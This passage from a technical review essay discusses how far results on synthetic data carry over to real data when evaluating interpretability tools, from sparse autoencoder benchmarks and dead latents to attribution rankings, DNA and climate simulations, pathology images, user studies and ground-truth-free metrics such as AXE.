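In reply, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when its underlying assumption holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real network, where the assumption may not hold. The argument is sensible, but it requires the synthetic task to be no harder than the real one in other ways. They matched the overlap between features to what they would expect if Gemma-2-2B had a billion features. That guess doesn't have to be very accurate. Overlap grows roughly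 with $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, so assuming a million features instead would reduce it by only about 18%. The number of features active at once is just as uncertain and affects the noise much more.

Passing a test on simulated activations is weaker evidence than failing one. TopK recovered nearly every feature in the simpler test by Korznikov and colleagues, but on Gemma-2-2B, partly random versions of TopK were still competitive with the ordinary version.

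As evidence of realism, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that five known findings from language models reappear on their benchmark:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on feature quality despite poor reconstructions.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern.
- SAE latents are worse detectors than classifiers trained with labels.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

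The contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit also held when they changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy, so it doesn't depend on one choice of settings. But they knew all five findings in advance, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Some of the findings also come from SAEBench, whose metrics Chanin later criticized.

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) made a prediction from synthetic activations and tested it on real ones. They wanted to know why SAEs with the same settings have almost no dead latents (ones that never fire) on GPT-2, while more than 70% are dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Some networks add a large, nearly constant offset to their activations. If, for example, this offset contributes −10 to a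 latent's input and the part that varies never exceeds 4, the latent can't fire.

Simon and colleagues measure the offset with $\gamma$, the length of the average activation vector divided by the overall size of the variation around it. For 100,000 samples, they calculate that the share of latents that start out dead in this way is about $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$. That share is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$ and about 39% at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. The formula closely matched their synthetic experiments. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, including vision models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that were dead for this reason. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

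They could check the prediction on real networks because counting dead latents doesn't require knowing the true features. SynthSAEBench adds a constant offset of length 0.5 to vectors with a typical length of 28, so it would hardly have revealed the problem. The offset was easy to add to a generator once somebody had noticed it in real activations, but nobody knows to add properties that haven't been noticed yet.

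Recovery is harder to check on real activations because the true directions are unknown. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs and used the average representation of each class as a substitute. For the TopK SAE, the best match to a class average had a mean cosine similarity of 0.517. The SAE may have missed the directions that CLIP uses, or CLIP may not represent a class by its average.

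## What does a score on synthetic data say about explanations of real images?

Suppose half of explanation methods work on photographs and half do not. On an easy synthetic task, 95% of the working methods pass, and so do 60% of the others. With these invented numbers, a method that fails has only an 11% chance of working on photographs, since $0.05/(0.05+0.40) \approx 0.11$. A method that passes has a 61% chance, which is not much higher than the 50% chance it had before the test.

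A failure is stronger evidence than a pass here because the task is easy. If only 20% of the other methods could pass, a pass would raise the chance that the method works to 83%. A failure is weaker evidence if the task is odd in a way that photographs are not. If some quirk made 40% of the working methods fail too, a failure would leave the chance at 50%. In AttributionLab's hand-built networks, for example, a failure caused by a wrong baseline is stronger evidence than one caused by the unusually abrupt colour detectors.

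To infer from a method's success on synthetic images that it will work on photographs, the tester has to argue that the synthetic images contained whatever makes photographs difficult. For instance, layer-wise relevance propagation did well on rendered scenes with a plain floor, but that result is weak evidence about photographs in which the lighting acts as a suppressor.

### Do synthetic and real rankings agree?

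According to *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), a synthetic benchmark should at least rank face recognition systems in the same order as a benchmark of real faces does, even if the accuracies differ. Researchers can check the order, as Odunlami and colleagues did for animal classifiers, because the real photographs have labels.

Nobody has the real scores for explanations, so testers need a substitute, such as human annotation. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected eight sets of real images with what they call ground-truth explanations. In five sets, these are human annotations. In lung scans, for example, a nodule counts if at least half of the radiologists marked it. The other three sets use the outline of the foreground object, so the reference explanation for each of 37 breeds of cat and dog is the whole animal. If a ranking of explanation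 methods on synthetic data agreed with their ranking on these sets, it would show that methods that find planted features also tend to highlight what people outline, but the classifier might still be using something else.

Another option is to remove part of the image and measure the effect. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) does this for FunnyBirds and ImageNet, with the same three architectures on both. For the birds, it compares each method's ranking of the body parts with the effect of painting over each part. For the photographs, it makes the same comparison using 16 squares per image, deleting each square instead of painting over it. It uses nearly 500 birds and more than 7,000 photographs per architecture.

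The paper never averages the two results into one ranking, which seems wise. The tests differ in what they remove, how they remove it, and how realistic the images are, so if they disagreed, we couldn't conclude that realism was the cause.

Real images also provide no single ranking for a synthetic benchmark to match. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight methods by deletion tests on satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet, using six convolutional architectures. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8. Rankings were strongly correlated in 5 of 18 comparisons when only the set of images changed, and in 2 of 18 when only the architecture changed. When the images and network stayed the same, the ranking from deleting the most relevant pixels first was not strongly correlated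 with the ranking from deleting the least relevant first in any of nine cases.

The rankings were stable only across snapshots of a single network during training. Guided Backpropagation, for example, did very well on ImageNet with one network but ranked third worst on food images with a network of the same design. Switching to ROAD, the refined deletion test, did not help in the four cases where Duan and colleagues tried it.

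Some of this disagreement surely comes from the deletion tests themselves, which depend on the fill-in value, but it still gives a useful standard of comparison. Most pairs of real image sets in this study had correlations below 0.8, so a synthetic ranking that had a correlation of 0.7 with ImageNet's would be less disappointing than it might look. The number of methods also matters, because with eight methods, two unrelated rankings have a correlation above 0.64 about one time in twenty.

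Few studies seem to rank the same methods on both synthetic and real images and report how well the rankings agree. This impression comes from two searches of a preprint server, so other such studies may well exist.

### Copying a real dataset

Liu and colleagues made a more direct check with their synthetic copy of the wine table. They trained three kinds of model on the real wines and on the copy, explained the predictions for the same held-out real wines, and measured how much the explanations differed. They found small differences and concluded that the copy was a good proxy.

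This check doesn't require a correct explanation, so in principle it would also work with images. But an explanation method that makes the same mistake for both models would pass. Liu and colleagues also compared the distributions directly, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average was 0.20 for the wines' features and 0.23 for their ratings. This comparison covers one feature at a time, so it could miss differences in how features combine.

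Their published scores also let us check how well a ranking of methods carries over from an invented task to the copy of a real table. The rank correlations below are calculated from those scores for seven methods, one of which outputs random numbers.

| Metric | What it checks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| True Shapley values | Agreement with the exact values | 0.96 |
| Faithfulness | Effect of replacing one feature | 0.86 |
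| Infidelity | Effect of adding noise to features | 0.59 |
| Remove and retrain | Loss of accuracy after retraining without top features | 0.18 |
| Monotonicity | Whether effects follow the order of the attributions | −0.25 |

The methods ranked in almost the same order on both tasks by one metric, but the two orders were unrelated by another. On the retraining metric, SHAPR fell from first place on the invented task to last on the wine copy, where it scored below random numbers. Monotonicity barely separates the methods, with all scores between 0.49 and 0.57, so its ranking is mostly noise and was unlikely to carry over. The models also differed (a neural network for the invented task and a decision tree for the wines), so the low correlations don't come from the data alone.

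Testing explanation methods while varying one property of the data gives a result that is easier to apply to other datasets than a single score. When Liu and colleagues explained linear regression models, most methods kept performing well until the correlation between features reached about 0.75. Someone with a real table of data can measure its correlations and check whether they are below that level. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually very strongly correlated, which is a reason to expect the methods to do worse on images, though distant pixels are less correlated.

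Liu and colleagues accept that there is almost certainly a gap between their datasets and real ones, and describe a trade-off between realism and having a known answer. The trade-off is less severe in some other fields than for photographs.

### Sea temperatures and DNA

In 2022, Antonios Mamalakis, Imme Ebert-Uphoff and Elizabeth Barnes published a benchmark for geoscience. Its inputs are synthetic maps of sea surface temperature, given as departures from the average at 458 grid points. They drew the maps from a normal distribution with covariances estimated from real observations. The quantity to predict is

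$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i),$$

where each $C_i$ is a function made of straight segments. The correct attribution for grid point $i$ is therefore $C_i(x_i)$.

This generator is more credible than a similar one for photographs would be. A grid point is the same place on Earth in every map, while a pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next. The distribution needs only 105,111 variances and covariances, compared with 11.3 billion for a standard colour image. Zero is a natural baseline because it means the usual temperature. The normal distribution is a simplification, however, because strong El Niño events warm the eastern Pacific more than La Niña events cool it.

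The rule for $y$ is invented, however, and its form favours some methods. If $C_i(0)=0$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives

$$\int_0^1 x_i\,C_i'(t x_i)\,dt = C_i(x_i),$$

which is exactly the answer key for a network that has learned the rule perfectly. The plain gradient gives the slope $C_i'(x_i)$ instead, so it misses saturated features. A low score for the gradient would show that it is the wrong tool for measuring contributions, which is useful to know. It would not show how any method copes when the effect of one ocean region depends on another.

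In genetics, the hidden factors come from experiments. Proteins that switch genes on and off bind to short patterns in DNA, called motifs, and laboratories can measure which letters a protein prefers at each position. Nobody has comparable measurements for the parts of a dog in an image. In 2017, Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje tested DeepLift by planting motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, in random DNA sequences and making the labels depend on which motifs were present. Biologists can also change a letter in real DNA and measure the effect in a cell, so they can check an explanation outside the simulation.

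But random letters are a poor model of the rest of the genome. In 2021, Eva Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje built more realistic simulations, based on experiments that show which stretches of DNA are accessible to proteins. A method based on Grad-CAM did badly on these, even though it had done well on a simpler DNA simulation. Integrated Gradients sometimes did worse than simply multiplying the gradient by the input. The researchers suggested that this was because its straight path from the baseline passes through inputs that are mixtures of letters, and so are not DNA.

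### Giant images modelled on pathology

Pathologists look at tissue images that may contain far more than a million pixels. In *A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers & their Explanations*, Machiraju, Plevritis and Mallick built synthetic versions based on properties that matter in such images. In one of their six scenarios, the classes differ in brightness. In another, large dark circles appear inside the objects of one class, as cancer cells might appear in healthy tissue. In a third, the classes share an overall shape, but in one class it is broken into many small copies.

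A seventh dataset uses the outlines of real cells from 184 lung cancer samples, half from each of two types of cancer. The cells' shapes and arrangements are realistic, but nobody wrote the rule that relates them to the type of cancer.

Machiraju and colleagues trained the standard network VGG-19 and a version with attention, which learns to weight some parts of the image more than others. The networks worked on small patches, and the researchers joined the patch explanations into one heatmap. They kept only the places with more than twice the average value and compared these with the key. On a score from 0 to 1, VGG-19 got 0 in five of the six synthetic scenarios and on the real cell outlines. The version with attention scored between 0.35 and 0.69 in the synthetic scenarios and 0.39 on the cells.

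The repeated failure of VGG-19 has been taken as a hint that the synthetic result generalizes, but it may have recurred because both kinds of data were scored with the same threshold. The zeros have no spread, which suggests that nothing in the heatmaps exceeded that threshold. This can happen even to a good heatmap. If an object fills 60% of the area and the heatmap is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.6, the threshold is 1.2, and the result is blank.

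Machiraju and colleagues also say that they measure plausibility (agreement with what a person would highlight), not faithfulness. They removed the background patches before training, which kept the networks from learning spurious cues there. Real slides have such cues, and finding them is one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation. So although the outlines are more realistic, the test doesn't show whether an explanation would reveal those cues.

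### What people learn from explanations of invented animals

A heatmap can be correct but useless to the person reading it. Liu and colleagues consider human trials the only foolproof test of explanations, but photographs make such trials hard to interpret. If you ask people whether a dog classifier uses the snout, many will say yes without looking at the explanation, and they may be right, so the trial measures what they already knew about dogs.

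In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used Peaky and Stretchy, the block animals of Two4Two, in a study with 240 people. Nobody has prior knowledge of these animals, so participants could get the answer only from the tutorial and the explanation. The position of one pair of limbs defined the class, and colour gave extra information when that position was ambiguous. Block shape was correlated with the limbs but added no information about the class.

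The researchers then changed one attribute at a time to check which ones the trained network used. Changing the limb position flipped 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for block shape. The network had therefore learned to use block shape even though the task didn't require it.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- **Image grid.** Fifty images sorted into five columns by the network's score, with no further explanation.
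- **Counterfactuals.** Rows in which an image gradually changes so that the network's answer changes too. The network was invertible, so the researchers could alter its internal numbers and turn them back into an image.
- **Concepts.** Example images with highlighted regions, each row representing a pattern that an algorithm had found inside the network.

Participants watched three tutorial videos, answered comprehension questions, and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance. They replaced 145 people who failed the checks or didn't finish in time. From the resulting 240 participants, they later dropped 48 whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the remaining 192.

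| Attribute | Correct answer | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb position | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the plain grid. They helped people notice the colour, but the background also changed very slightly in the altered images. Twelve people noticed this change and wrongly concluded that the background mattered.

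The concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Colour, shape and posture all belong to the same animal, so highlighting the animal doesn't show which of them the network uses. Many participants also expected the algorithm to highlight a relevant attribute completely and in every image.

Sixt and colleagues count the animal's posture as irrelevant, which is debatable. Rotating or bending the animal flipped about 3.5% of predictions, almost as many as changing the block shape. They distinguish the two because changing the shape tended to push the score in a consistent direction, whereas changing the posture pushed it either way. Someone who called posture relevant was wrong by this standard, but not if "relevant" means that a change can alter the prediction.

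Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on Two4Two would probably do badly on natural images with overlapping features. The argument is fairly strong for the concepts, because the cause of their failure also exists in photographs. A highlighted face, for instance, doesn't show whether a network uses skin colour, age or expression. The argument is weaker about how badly the concepts would do on photographs, for two reasons. People could recognize and name a row of highlighted wheels or fur more easily than highlighted blocks. The patterns were also only weakly correlated with this network's output, and another network might have produced clearer ones.

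The good result for the image grid is harder to apply to real images. The researchers told participants which five attributes to consider, and fifty images are enough to check five attributes. A photograph has countless attributes, and the user has to think of the right one. In practice, people also use prior knowledge to interpret explanations. A radiologist can tell that a highlighted hospital tag has nothing to do with the disease, while someone who expects a network to look at the lungs may accept a poor heatmap because it covers them. Schuessler and colleagues removed this knowledge to get a clean experiment, so they couldn't measure whether it helps or harms.

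### Evaluating without a known answer

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) list the search for "true explanations" among the fallacies of the field. They object that for some problems nobody can construct a ground truth, that a mismatch may reveal a flaw in the model rather than the explanation, and that several explanations may be equally valid. They prefer to judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its intended user. They also reject user studies as the ultimate test, because a tool for developers may be useful even if nobody else can understand it.

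They mainly object to comparing heatmaps with an expert's mask on real images, and those objections are convincing. They allow that a known answer may be appropriate in highly controlled settings and cite CLEVR-XAI, which Samek co-created. Measuring benefit still requires a known answer. To show that developers fix more bugs with an explanation than without it, someone must know what the bugs were.

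*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes three requirements for evaluating explanations on tabular data. The standard should depend on the input, since a model may use different features for different people. It should also depend on the model. It should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, which rules out most deletion tests.

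They show that common comparisons with a fixed key violate the first two. Suppose the key is a linear model's coefficients, 0.7 and 0.3, and the metric checks only signs and ranks. Every explanation with two positive numbers and the larger one first gets a perfect score, whatever the input. The scores stay the same if the coefficients change to 0.99 and 0.01, or to 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature is almost irrelevant in one model and almost as important as the first feature in the other.

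This is a good argument against fixed keys and rank-based scoring, but synthetic data doesn't require either. The removal test in FunnyBirds comes close to meeting all three requirements, because its key depends on the bird and the network, and the network's training images included incomplete birds.

AXE, the alternative from Rawal and colleagues, measures how well an explanation's top-ranked features predict the model's output across the dataset. Using AXE also means choosing what an explanation should show. In the blood-marker example, the baseline measurement alone doesn't predict the output of $x_1 - x_2$, so an explanation limited to one feature scores better if it names the marker. If one feature is an exact copy of another and the model uses only the original, an explanation that names the copy scores just as well. For example, a lender's model might use an applicant's sex, and an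 explanation that named only a perfect proxy for sex would get a perfect score.

We can see these consequences because the examples specify what the model does. Any metric that works without a known answer needs a check of this kind, and some checks are possible on real photographs too. For example, Domeniconi and colleagues used uninformative heatmaps for 1,000 ImageNet images to expose flaws in Average Drop and ADCC. This check can eliminate bad metrics, but it can't show whether the remaining ones rank two reasonable explanations correctly.

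Rawal and colleagues also test AXE against a known attack in which someone builds a discriminatory model so that LIME and SHAP don't reveal its use of a protected attribute. AXE detects the deception. The test is convincing because the researchers know that the attacker built the model to use the protected attribute.
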